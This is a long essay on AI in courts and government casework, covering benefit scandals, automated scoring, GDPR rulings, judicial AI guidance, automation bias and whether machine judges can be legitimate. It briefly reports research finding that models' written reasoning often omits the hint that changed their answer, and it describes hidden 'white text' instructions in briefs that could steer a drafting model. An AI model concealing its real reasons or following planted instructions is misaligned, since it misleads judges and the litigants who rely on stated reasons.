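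The worst harm came next, when the tax authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share of the costs were entitled to nothing. Suppose a year's childcare cost €12,000, of which the benefit covered €10,000, and the mother could prove she had paid €1,800 of her €2,000 share. She would have to repay the full €10,000 because she could not prove she had paid the remaining €200. The authority often refused payment plans to parents it suspected of intent or gross negligence. Families lost their homes and jobs, and some marriages broke down. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

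It isn't clear how much of this the model caused. Many of the best-known cases began with human investigators, who suspected particular childcare agencies of fraud and stopped benefits for all of those agencies' customers. In one operation in 2014 they cut off around 300 families. People also chose the harsh reading of the law, which the Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld for years before reversing its position in October 2019. The model directed suspicion towards certain people, who then faced a rule that turned small mistakes into large debts.

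Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, spent years trying to obtain the authority's files. The national ombudsman criticised the 2014 operation in 2017, and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL pursued the story with help from members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that officials, legislators and judges had all failed the parents, and the government resigned the next month. Officials had formally made the decisions throughout, so having a human decide at the end of the process had done little to protect the parents.

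### AI in casework today

Agencies now use AI to select cases, gather evidence and summarise files, and they nearly always say that staff make the decisions. Some laws, including European data protection law, restrict fully automated decisions. AI summaries carry the same risk in agencies as in judges' chambers.

Britain's Home Office has published one of the few error rates for an LLM in this kind of work. In April 2025 it reported that a tool it had tested for summarising asylum interviews saved caseworkers 23 minutes per case, but that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. Staff removed these from the trial, so the time saving presumably comes from the better summaries. In everyday use, someone would have to find the faulty summaries first. Asylum decisions often depend on whether a person has told a consistent story, and a caseworker who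 read only a faulty summary might blame the applicant for an inconsistency that the software had introduced.

The main automated tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), Automated Decision Support, may not be an LLM. Since December 2021 it has collected veterans' records and summarised the medical evidence for claims examiners. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the department counted just over 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in the 2021 financial year and more than 329,000 in 2026. The department says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. Claims also rose after Congress extended benefits in 2022 to more veterans exposed to toxic smoke, which would produce more errors on its own. But reviewers have been sending back a growing share of decisions, which the rise in claims alone does not explain.

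Stronger evidence about a separate part of the department comes from an April 2026 audit report by the VA's inspector general, which said that 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters had left out findings in the veteran's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. A veteran who receives such a letter could easily conclude that an appeal is hopeless. According to one member of Congress, the department has lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, so fewer people can notice such gaps. At the July hearing a VA official repeated that a trained employee decides every disability claim.

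The Dutch practice of scoring people for investigation continues elsewhere, with more caution. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab, who say that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and people who were not from the UK. They also found that only 21% of reviews uncover a payment error. This is a reason to object to the reviews, but also a reason to want a more accurate model, which would spare some of the roughly four in five people who go through an intrusive review that finds no error. But the department keeps some of the selection criteria secret so that fraudsters cannot evade them, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new model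 is more accurate or just flags different people.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) listed 225 uses of AI as of December 2025. Its inspector general examined five high-impact ones that help to select work for staff, and found that two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data quality testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). The managers said they had checked the data. All five systems draw on a data warehouse whose web page advises users not to rely on it in place of the original records when making operational decisions. The IRS would struggle to show that the models select the right taxpayers, though the audit does not show that they make errors.

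Financial pressure is also pushing American state agencies to use AI. States face penalties if their food stamp programmes make too many payment errors, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that they are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications. The federal measure behind these penalties counts overpayments and underpayments to people who receive food stamps. It does not count eligible people whom a state turns away, so a state could improve its score with overly strict software that wrongly rejects eligible applicants.

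Staff are supposed to catch such mistakes, but an IT official at the Agriculture Department, which runs the food stamp programme nationally, thinks the department no longer has the workforce to keep a person checking what its AI does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The official was speaking about the department's use of AI in general.

### If officials detected every offence

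People who enforce rules have always had some freedom, known as official discretion, to decide whether and how to apply them in each case. The warden who stopped Ms Reed, for example, could have told her to get off and push. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that the everyday choices of police officers, teachers and caseworkers effectively become public policy, regardless of the official text.

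Officials also miss most minor offences because they cannot be everywhere. Kolt expects AI agents to remove this limit, for example by watching street cameras and issuing traffic fines, and perhaps in time by deciding which laws to enforce and against whom. This could lead to what legal scholars call perfect enforcement, in which the authorities discover and penalise even the smallest breach. He thinks this would probably worsen people's relationship with the law.

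Automated enforcement can make a law a stronger deterrent without any change to its wording. Since Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment, economists have treated the deterrent effect of a penalty as depending on its size and the chance of getting caught. If a council fines people £100 for riding in a park and wardens catch one rider in 50, each ride costs £2 on average. Cameras that catch every rider raise the cost to £100, making the by-law 50 times as expensive to break even though no councillor voted for the increase.

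The council could respond by cutting the fine to £2 or exempting slow scooters. That might even be an improvement, since the councillors would have to decide openly what now depends on luck and on how tired the wardens are. But a country has thousands of old rules that legislators wrote assuming officials would enforce them only now and then. Revising them all would take years, and in the meantime the machines would enforce them as written.

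Kolt is more concerned about protest and reform. People sometimes break an unjust law to show what is wrong with it, and those who want to challenge a law might be penalized before they could put their case to a court. Such penalties are less of a threat to some kinds of protest. The students who sat down at segregated lunch counters in the American South in 1960 expected to be arrested, and their arrests helped the cause. Cameras would not have deterred them, although being locked out of the building might have.

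The argument is stronger for people who broke the law quietly. Same-sex couples in many countries lived together for decades while their relationships were crimes, and their neighbours gradually saw that the law protected nobody. If the police had detected and prosecuted every couple, far fewer people would have had the chance to change their minds.

Partial enforcement also creates injustices, because officials don't exercise mercy evenly. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2020) analysed around 95 million American traffic stops and found that Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when officers find it harder to see a driver's race. Selection by computer can be just as uneven. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though the agency does not collect data on race. Much of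 the gap came from how the IRS chose whom to audit among people claiming a tax credit for low earners. A camera that reports every speeding car would at least give drivers no reason to suspect that they were singled out.

This is a good argument for enforcing some rules completely, perhaps including speed limits. But whoever controls the system can still choose whom to pursue. Kolt warns that companies could direct AI agents to enforce the laws that suit their business, and that authoritarian governments could use such agents against dissent. Even without bad intentions, someone has to set the threshold at which the system sends a letter. Discretion would then pass from the warden, who can see that Ms Reed is carrying her shopping home on a bad knee, to an official who sets one threshold for every park in the country.

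Detection would also be complete only for people on whom agencies already have good data, and they have far more data on some people than on others. Robodebt relied on the pay that employers reported to the tax office. The kitchen hand's employer had reported all his pay, so the kitchen hand received a demand for money he didn't owe. A builder who claimed the same benefit while working for undeclared cash would have received no demand.

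## Who answers for a legal decision that a machine shaped

To fight his debt, the kitchen hand would have to find out who decided he owed it and why. Courts normally make this easy. A named magistrate signed the £60 order against Ms Reed and gave reasons for treating her scooter as a vehicle. She can read the by-law and the warden's notes that the magistrate relied on. If the reasoning is wrong, she can appeal, and if she wins, the higher court quashes the order and she gets her money back. People who can't learn the grounds of a decision can make little use of a right to appeal it. Contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn those grounds and have the decision reconsidered, therefore depends on all these steps.

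A model that supplies the draft, a score or the reasons can weaken each step, even if everyone follows the rules:

| Step | What Ms Reed needs | How a model can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| A named decision-maker | Someone who considered her case | The magistrate signs a draft she has barely read |
| Stated reasons | The considerations that led to the order | The model writes good reasons for a result that had other causes |
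| Access to the grounds | The evidence and rules behind the order | A company keeps its scoring method secret, or nobody saves the prompt |
| Appeal | A fresh look by someone who might disagree | The appeal judges work from the same model's summary |
| Remedy | Her money back | The court corrects her case and the software repeats the error in others |

The remedy failed in Robodebt because the tribunal cancelled individual debts while the department kept using income averaging. False reasons for a decision may be harder to deal with, because they can look exactly like true ones.

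### Reasons that come after the decision

Suppose a magistrate concludes that the by-law is meant to protect people on foot from fast machines, and fines Ms Reed because a scooter can do 15 miles an hour. A colleague decides to fine her because he dislikes scooters, then asks an LLM for a justification. It gives the same argument, and the two judgments could match word for word. If Ms Reed then proves that her scooter can't outrun a jogger, the first magistrate has to reconsider because she relied on its speed, but her colleague can ask the LLM for another argument.

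Courts have long been suspicious of reasons given after a decision. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. In 1995 the English Court of Appeal refused to let Westminster City Council defend a housing decision with a different reason from the one in its letter to the applicant, Mr Ermakov. In such cases, courts can tell that a reason is new from its date. But an official using an LLM can decide on instinct and have four pages of reasons five minutes later, before the letter goes out, so the dates would not reveal that the reasons came after the decision.

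Even when a model proposes the outcome itself, its stated reasons may not be what produced that outcome. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may do better, but a court would have to test that before relying on it.

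A dishonest litigant could exploit this weakness. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), which applies in England and Wales, warns about "white text", words in a white font on a white page that a computer can read but a person can't see. If a brief hid an instruction to favour one party and the model followed it, the draft might contain respectable reasons and no mention of the instruction.

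An auditor can rerun a model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a human judge. Suppose a housing office's LLM recommends refusing an application because a bank statement is missing. The auditor runs the file 100 times with the statement and 100 times without it, and gets about 90 refusals in each set. The missing statement is then probably not the real reason. If replacing the applicant's foreign surname cuts the refusals to 20, the auditor has learned that the surname affects the recommendation, which the written reasons would not have revealed.

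### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which she has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let her have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. A government agency will usually rely on an authorising law, so legislatures can permit automated decisions if they also provide adequate protection.

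Because of the word "solely", a company could seemingly avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve", or by splitting the work so that the machine's owner decides nothing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made an argument of the latter kind after a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers. CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, recounts that when she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

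The German court that first heard the case saw that if only the lender made a decision, nobody would have to answer for the score that had led the lender to refuse OQ a loan. SCHUFA would owe her no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The lender would owe her one but could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

The Court of Justice closed the gap by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in making, carrying out or ending a contract, as National Law Review explains. This comes close to recognising de facto authority in law, since the test depends on how lenders use the score, regardless of who signs the refusal.

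By the same logic, a draft judgment that a tired judge always signs would be an automated decision. But the ruling concerned a credit agency's probability estimate, and a court would have to extend it a long way to cover such a draft. "Strongly" is also vague, and the evidence of how strongly a lender draws on a score is in the lender's files. A lender that turns down 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores evidently draws strongly on the scores. It is harder to tell if staff overrule the score in one case in five, and they could choose to do so only where little is at stake.

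In February 2025 the Court of Justice considered what kind of explanation people can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The refusal was odd because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had ruled that Dun & Bradstreet owed her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing this ruling did not know what the company should hand over, so it asked the Court of Justice.

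According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to show how far different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with two more years at the same address. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's. National law may not automatically exclude the customer's right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is involved.

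This suits LLMs better than one might expect. The customer would learn nothing from the billions of numbers inside a model, and an explanation generated by the model might not be reliable. But the company can rerun her file with one detail changed, as the housing auditor did. The result would explain the decision without justifying it. If she learns that she would have got the phone with a different postcode, she knows how the system treated her and has grounds for a complaint.

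The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more tolerant of secret scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known case on the subject. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk for reoffending, and sent him to prison for six years. The company would not reveal how it weighted the factors. The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence because the score was not decisive and Loomis could check the information that went into it. It required future reports to include written warnings about the tool's limits. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Nobody could test that statement, or Judge Wingate's assurance in the *Fitch* case that the AI errors had not affected his core reasoning. COMPAS is an older kind of technology,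 but people must also take a judge's word when she says that an AI draft merely confirmed her view.

The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. Suppliers will have to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act also goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR by including a right to an explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision with significant effects, even if a human made the decision.

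Systems that only anonymise judgments are outside the high-risk class, and systems that perform only a preparatory task may be too. A supplier could argue that its summaries only prepare a judge to decide. Classification also depends heavily on the supplier's intended purpose for the system, and a general chatbot used by a clerk does not clearly fit the class. Until the end of 2027, the main limits on a European judge's use of AI will come from data protection law, procedural rules and guidance that judges write for themselves.

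### What judges may hand over

Judges elsewhere also work mostly under guidance of this kind. The judge who signs a decision answers for it everywhere, but the senior judges and officials who write the guidance differ on what a judge may delegate. The table summarises four sets of guidance, two of which overlap in Quebec.

| Guidance | AI may help with | Ruled out or discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec's courts (September 2026) | Revising or translating the judge's own text, chronologies, descriptive summaries | Legal reasoning, evidence, outcomes, writing reasons |
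| Canadian Judicial Council (October 2026) | Similar tasks, and, with independent checks, finding inconsistencies in evidence | Deciding law or facts, credibility, guilt or sentence |
| England and Wales (October 2025 and October 2026) | Summaries, administrative work, recalling law the judge would recognise | Legal research and analysis, determining outcomes |
| US federal courts (interim, July 2025) | Tasks that each court defines for approved tools | Core judicial functions, including deciding cases |

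Quebec's chief justices adopted the strictest version. According to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, their guidelines followed a March 2026 newspaper report that a Quebec judge's decision had cited nonexistent cases. Judges may not blame an error on the tool. They may use AI to correct or translate text they have written themselves, but Vernier (2026) notes in *« Juger est un acte exclusivement humain »* that this does not extend to draft judgments. This excludes the texts that judges most need to get right, but with good reason, since the courts do not yet have a secure, approved tool.

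Quebec's guidelines also distinguish descriptive selection from normative selection. A model may report who said what and in what order, but it may not determine what is relevant or credible. This distinction will be difficult to maintain in practice, because a ten-page summary of a 5,000-page transcript leaves out nearly everything, and writing it requires judging what matters. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, objects that a model which may only repeat testimony cannot point out contradictions, which it is good at noticing. Vernier (2026), in *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire*, reports that Shniger agrees with the substance of the guidelines but would have preferred mandatory training.

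The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, which cover federally appointed judges, allow the use Shniger has in mind. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) reports that the council classes the search for inconsistencies as high-risk and requires an independent check. A judge of Quebec's Superior Court comes under both documents. The council's guidelines apparently let her use AI to look for inconsistencies, but under the other document she should probably refrain.

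England and Wales are more willing to experiment. Sir Colin Birss, who put a paragraph from ChatGPT into a judgment in 2023, wrote the judiciary's October 2026 position statement. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes his rule that AI must not "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion". The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. The statement sits alongside the October 2025 guidance, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026), and that guidance requires judges always to read the underlying documents. This is probably the most useful requirement in any of these texts, because a judge who has read the documents can notice what a summary omits.

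It is also the hardest rule to keep when there are too many files. Britain's immigration tribunals had a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals when they began training judges on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, the tool can list the issues in dispute and use the list to fill in a decision template. Judges are told not to use it for analysis, and the courts service says the tool does not weigh evidence or arguments. But a list of issues shapes the analysis that follows. Suppose an asylum seeker says he fled both the police and a family feud, and the list mentions only the police. The template would have no heading for the feud, and the judge would have to remember it from her own reading.

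American federal judges have looser instructions. In a letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described interim guidance that cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and urges extreme caution with novel legal questions. Under the guidance, judges and staff should independently verify all AI output. The judiciary has never published the guidance. A task force has since made 30 recommendations and expects to produce more guidance within a year, according to InternetUA's summary of a Reuters report from September 2026. Binding rules look less likely. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that officials are moving towards shelving their most prominent attempt.

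UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, wrote its guidelines for courts worldwide. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* describes 15 principles, which emphasise human oversight and auditability. The guidelines are not binding, but many courts had no others to follow. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 44% of judges and other court professionals already used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisations had issued guidelines or offered training.

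Much of this guidance favours judges over litigants on disclosure. Judges in England and Wales are not generally obliged to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, and the Canadian council takes a similar view of individual judges. American federal judges need only consider whether to disclose. One argument for this approach is that judges have never had to reveal which paragraphs a clerk drafted. Another is that losing parties might appeal whenever a judge disclosed using a tool such as Copilot. But Ms Reed cannot challenge a slanted prompt that she doesn't know about. A court could meet both concerns by keeping the prompts and drafts on file, out of public view. An appeal judge could then inspect them if there were grounds for suspicion, whereas without them there would be little to audit.

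Somebody also has to enforce the duty to check. According to a judge quoted in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026), a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the parties' citations. Such a reprimand gives other judges a reason to look up citations, but not to question a draft that cites only real cases.

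### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

All these rules rest on the assumption that human reviewers will catch most of a machine's mistakes. Psychologists have doubted this since well before LLMs. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about four times in ten, while students without an aid missed hardly any of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most followed it, even though instruments they knew to be reliable showed it was wrong.

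A small medical trial comes closer to the position of a judge who is given a draft. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan an LLM's advice on six cases, and for half of the doctors they planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, so the AI Act's aim of having overseers "remain aware" of automation bias may not be enough.

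People also defer to human advisers, however. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because news of the childcare benefits scandal had made them wary.

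Judges do not simply obey risk scores either. In nearly 1,900 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the judge saw a risk score before deciding. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not make the judges' decisions significantly more accurate, and that following it mechanically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges who received risk scores at sentencing often departed from them, for example by being lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as riskier because of their age.

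These results are reassuring about judges' independence, but they weaken the case that a human and a machine together will do better than either alone. A draft may also be harder to resist than a score, because a judge who sees "4 out of 6" still has to decide what to do with it and write her own reasons, while a draft already contains a decision and the reasons for it. Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky suggests that judges follow a recommendation partly to protect themselves from blame. When the tool recommended release, judges released more people, apparently because they could point to the recommendation if a defendant committed another crime.

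Evidence about lawyers checking LLM text is thinner. In 2025 Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 American law students complete realistic assignments with and without AI. AI made them much faster and usually improved their work. But students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no legal database attached, handed in more invented material than students working alone, although they could have looked up every case. Those who used a tool with retrieval handed in about as much invented material as those without AI. The participants were students using a 2024 model, and they wrote memos rather than judgments. No one seems to have published a more direct test, in which judges review drafts with planted legal errors.

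Suppose an agency issues 100,000 decisions a year from AI drafts, 2% of the drafts are wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of the errors. The reviewers correct 800 of the 2,000 wrong drafts, and officials sign and issue the other 1,200.

Reviewers also introduce errors. If they wrongly changed just 1% of the 98,000 correct drafts, they would add 980 errors to the 1,200 they had missed, for a total of 2,180. That is slightly more than the 2,000 there would be without review. A better model reduces errors, but by less if people trust it more. Suppose the error rate falls to 1% and reviewers, who now see bad drafts less often, catch 20% of them instead of 40%. Leaving aside the reviewers' own mistakes, 800 wrong decisions would go out instead of 1,200, so fewer people would be harmed even though review had become half as effective.

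Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. He thinks such policies can do harm by making a faulty system look safe, and he wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt the system. On this view, a signature on each of the 1,200 wrong decisions would do harm by suggesting that somebody had answered for them.

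A judge could reduce her exposure to automation bias by writing her own decision first and then asking a model what she has missed, instead of starting from a model's draft. Judges can already use the immigration tribunals' tool this way, to compare a finished decision with the evidence and the parties' arguments. This approach saves less time, which is presumably why few people promote it.

Courts could also measure how often their judges catch errors in drafts. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, both to keep screeners alert and to count how many they miss. A tribunal could similarly give a judge an occasional draft with a known legal error and, if she signed it, stop it before it reached the parties. Judges would probably dislike this strongly, but the tribunal would learn whether its catch rate was 40% or worse.

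## Whether law made or applied by machines can be legitimate

The legitimacy of legal decisions raises three questions: whether the decisions are good, whether the procedure is fair, and whether the decision-maker has the right to decide. Suppose the tribunal plants errors for five years and finds that the model makes half as many legal mistakes as the judges who check its drafts. Somebody would soon propose letting the model decide the cases. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, already calls the pull of AI-drafted rulings on overburdened courts "likely irresistible". But the model's low error rate would answer only the first question.

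A decision can be correct without being made fairly or by someone with the authority to make it. James Shull, the Virginia judge who tossed a coin to decide custody, had the right to decide the case and may by luck have chosen the better parent, but his procedure was indefensible. A tax professor who heard both sides of her neighbour's dispute with the tax office might decide it fairly and correctly, but her decision would not bind anyone.

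### Judging the opinion and not its author

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, makes the boldest case for machine judges. He wrote before LLMs could draft a plausible judgment and presented his essay as a thought experiment. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What matters in a judge is the quality of the output, whatever process produces it.
2. The best available measure of a legal opinion is whether it persuades expert readers.
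3. A machine might one day persuade them at least as often as the average judge does.
4. If so, we should be willing to let it decide cases.

Volokh proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel evaluates the opinions without knowing which come from the program. The program only has to match the average, because it would replace average judges. He compares its later use to the way a law firm treats a young lawyer. At first the partners check every brief, but once they trust her judgement in general, they make her a partner and stop checking. He accepts that American courts would need constitutional authorisation to trust a machine in this way, and suggests trying it in arbitration first.

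The second premise is the weak one. Volokh requires the panel to be convinced by an argument, not just to admire its craft, but a good enough writer may be able to convince readers of either result. The legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found no unsound analysis in them. A panel that read only the opinion in favour of a tenant might agree with it, and might have agreed just as readily with the same model's opinion for the landlord.

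The panel could instead read the best opinion for each side before choosing. That would be a fairer test, but in doubtful cases its members would probably split according to their views of what the law ought to be. Volokh expects this, and suggests that rival programs could follow different judicial philosophies and that elected politicians, or experts whom voters elect, could choose between them. This is a sensible answer, but it means that legitimacy now depends on somebody having the right to choose the panel, as well as on good output.

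### A better guide than one's own judgement

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a student of Hart's, proposed a theory of when anyone has a right of this kind. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally justified if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. Ms Reed already has a reason not to injure people in the park. If an engineer who has studied the paths sets a limit of 8 miles an hour, she will probably do better by keeping to it than by guessing what is safe. She should then let the limit settle how fast she rides, rather than weigh it against her own guess.

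This test does not obviously require the authority to be human. A taxpayer who makes a mistake in one year out of five on her own, but in one year out of fifty with official software, has good reason to accept the software's figure. But such authority would vary from person to person. Raz thought a government might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs. Similarly, the kitchen hand in the Robodebt example knew better than any software what he had earned each fortnight.

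Raz added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Whom to marry is an obvious case, and what a town's park is for may be another. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that a good reason to follow an expert does not give the expert standing to demand obedience. You might be foolish to ignore an excellent financial adviser, but she cannot order you to save more. A court order, by contrast, is a demand that bailiffs enforce. Raz's test therefore explains well when people should rely on a machine, but it does not seem enough to explain why the machine's answer should bind someone who refuses to follow it.

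Many people would settle for any competent decision if it came soon. Volokh expects AI judges to make courts cheaper, quicker and more open to people who cannot afford lawyers. He offers no data, but many low-income people do lack legal help. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. A tenant facing a year's wait to recover her deposit might reasonably prefer a machine's ruling this week, with a right of appeal to a person.

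Cheap rulings would also help whoever sues most often. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that debt claims had come to dominate the civil work of American state courts, and that in places with data, over 70% of them ended in default judgments, usually because the defendant never responded. If a ruling cost a dollar, companies that buy old debts could afford to sue over much smaller sums, and many defendants would still not respond. Langford reports in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* that optimists expect automation to democratise legal services, while critics fear new forms of social control and inequality. Both could be right about debt cases. An LLM that helped people without lawyers write a defence could give them much of the benefit without replacing the judge.

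### What a human judge might add

Frank Pasquale's 2019 article "A Rule of Persons, Not Machines" argues that due process depends on explanations from persons, for persons, and that a responsible person must put the reasons for a decision into language. Pasquale also doubted that software could replace this communication. That doubt looks weaker now that an LLM can write an explanation most litigants would understand, though the explanation may not give the real reasons for the decision. Better models do not affect the demand for a responsible person. People can criticise or remove a judge who treats a tenant unfairly. A company may pay compensation for what its model did, but the model never undertook to treat anybody fairly. Volokh replies that oaths and a sense of responsibility are only means to sound results. That seems partly right, but a party who loses her home through a correct decision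 may also want somebody to take responsibility for it.

Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, says ethics is about the right way to conduct our lives. On this broad view, how people treat each other in reaching a result can matter as well as the result. In a 2022 essay, he contrasted a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient mainly wants the diagnosis to be correct, while a convicted person may also care whether the sentence comes from a fellow human being who can answer for it. Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle. They add that relying too much on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. This second point applies better to COMPAS than to an LLM, which can read a tenant's letter about her illness. Even so, human flaws alone do not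 show that a machine should take over.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy the people who judge should be liable to be judged in turn. A juror who convicts a neighbour of burglary knows that other neighbours could one day try her, so she can think "there but for the grace of God go I", and the verdict becomes a form of self-rule. Nobody can imprison or evict a machine, so they conclude that it should not sit in judgment even if it gets better results, at least until the legal system also has robot defendants.

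Human judges often fail this test too. An immigration judge is usually in no danger of deportation, and a wealthy appeal judge will probably never face eviction. In a dispute between two companies, it is hard to say what changing places would mean. Either much ordinary judging is defective, or role reversal is not always necessary. The argument works best for criminal juries, which are its main example. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if one of those ends is to discourage judges from imposing burdens they will never bear, elected politicians who live under the same rules could limit what a machine may impose. But no substitute will be good enough if citizens should punish one another only in person.

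In a follow-up article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role reversal makes mercy easier and that mercy can't be automated, even in principle. Volokh would answer that a litigant needs a compassionate judgment rather than a compassionate judge, and that the panel could test for this. The tenant who missed her deadline while in hospital would keep her flat whether a judge or a machine spared her. Perhaps the machine would only be applying a more complicated rule, whereas the judge would be choosing to let her off. That difference is real, but most tenants would presumably accept the flat from either. The case for human mercy therefore has to rest on what showing mercy means for the community as well as on what the tenant receives.

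### A right to a well-made decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that people have a general right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains that he examined the possible justifications for one, including accuracy, the chance to take part and receive reasons, and attention to the individual, and found each inadequate. Human officials often fail to provide these things, and a well-designed automated system might provide some of them. Huq would prefer a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

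In his Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq describes this as a claim to be treated by a well-calibrated instrument. He warns that individual appeals can add errors. Suppose an algorithm grades pupils, and most complaints come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. Human reviewers might wrongly raise many of those marks. Huq therefore wants reviews to examine the whole system's performance as well as single cases.

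This is persuasive where there is a right answer that someone can eventually check, such as whether a defendant on bail returns for trial. It does not help with Ms Reed's scooter, where there is no known answer to calibrate against. A low overall error rate also does little for the kitchen hand if his case is one of the errors, so he would still need to be able to appeal.

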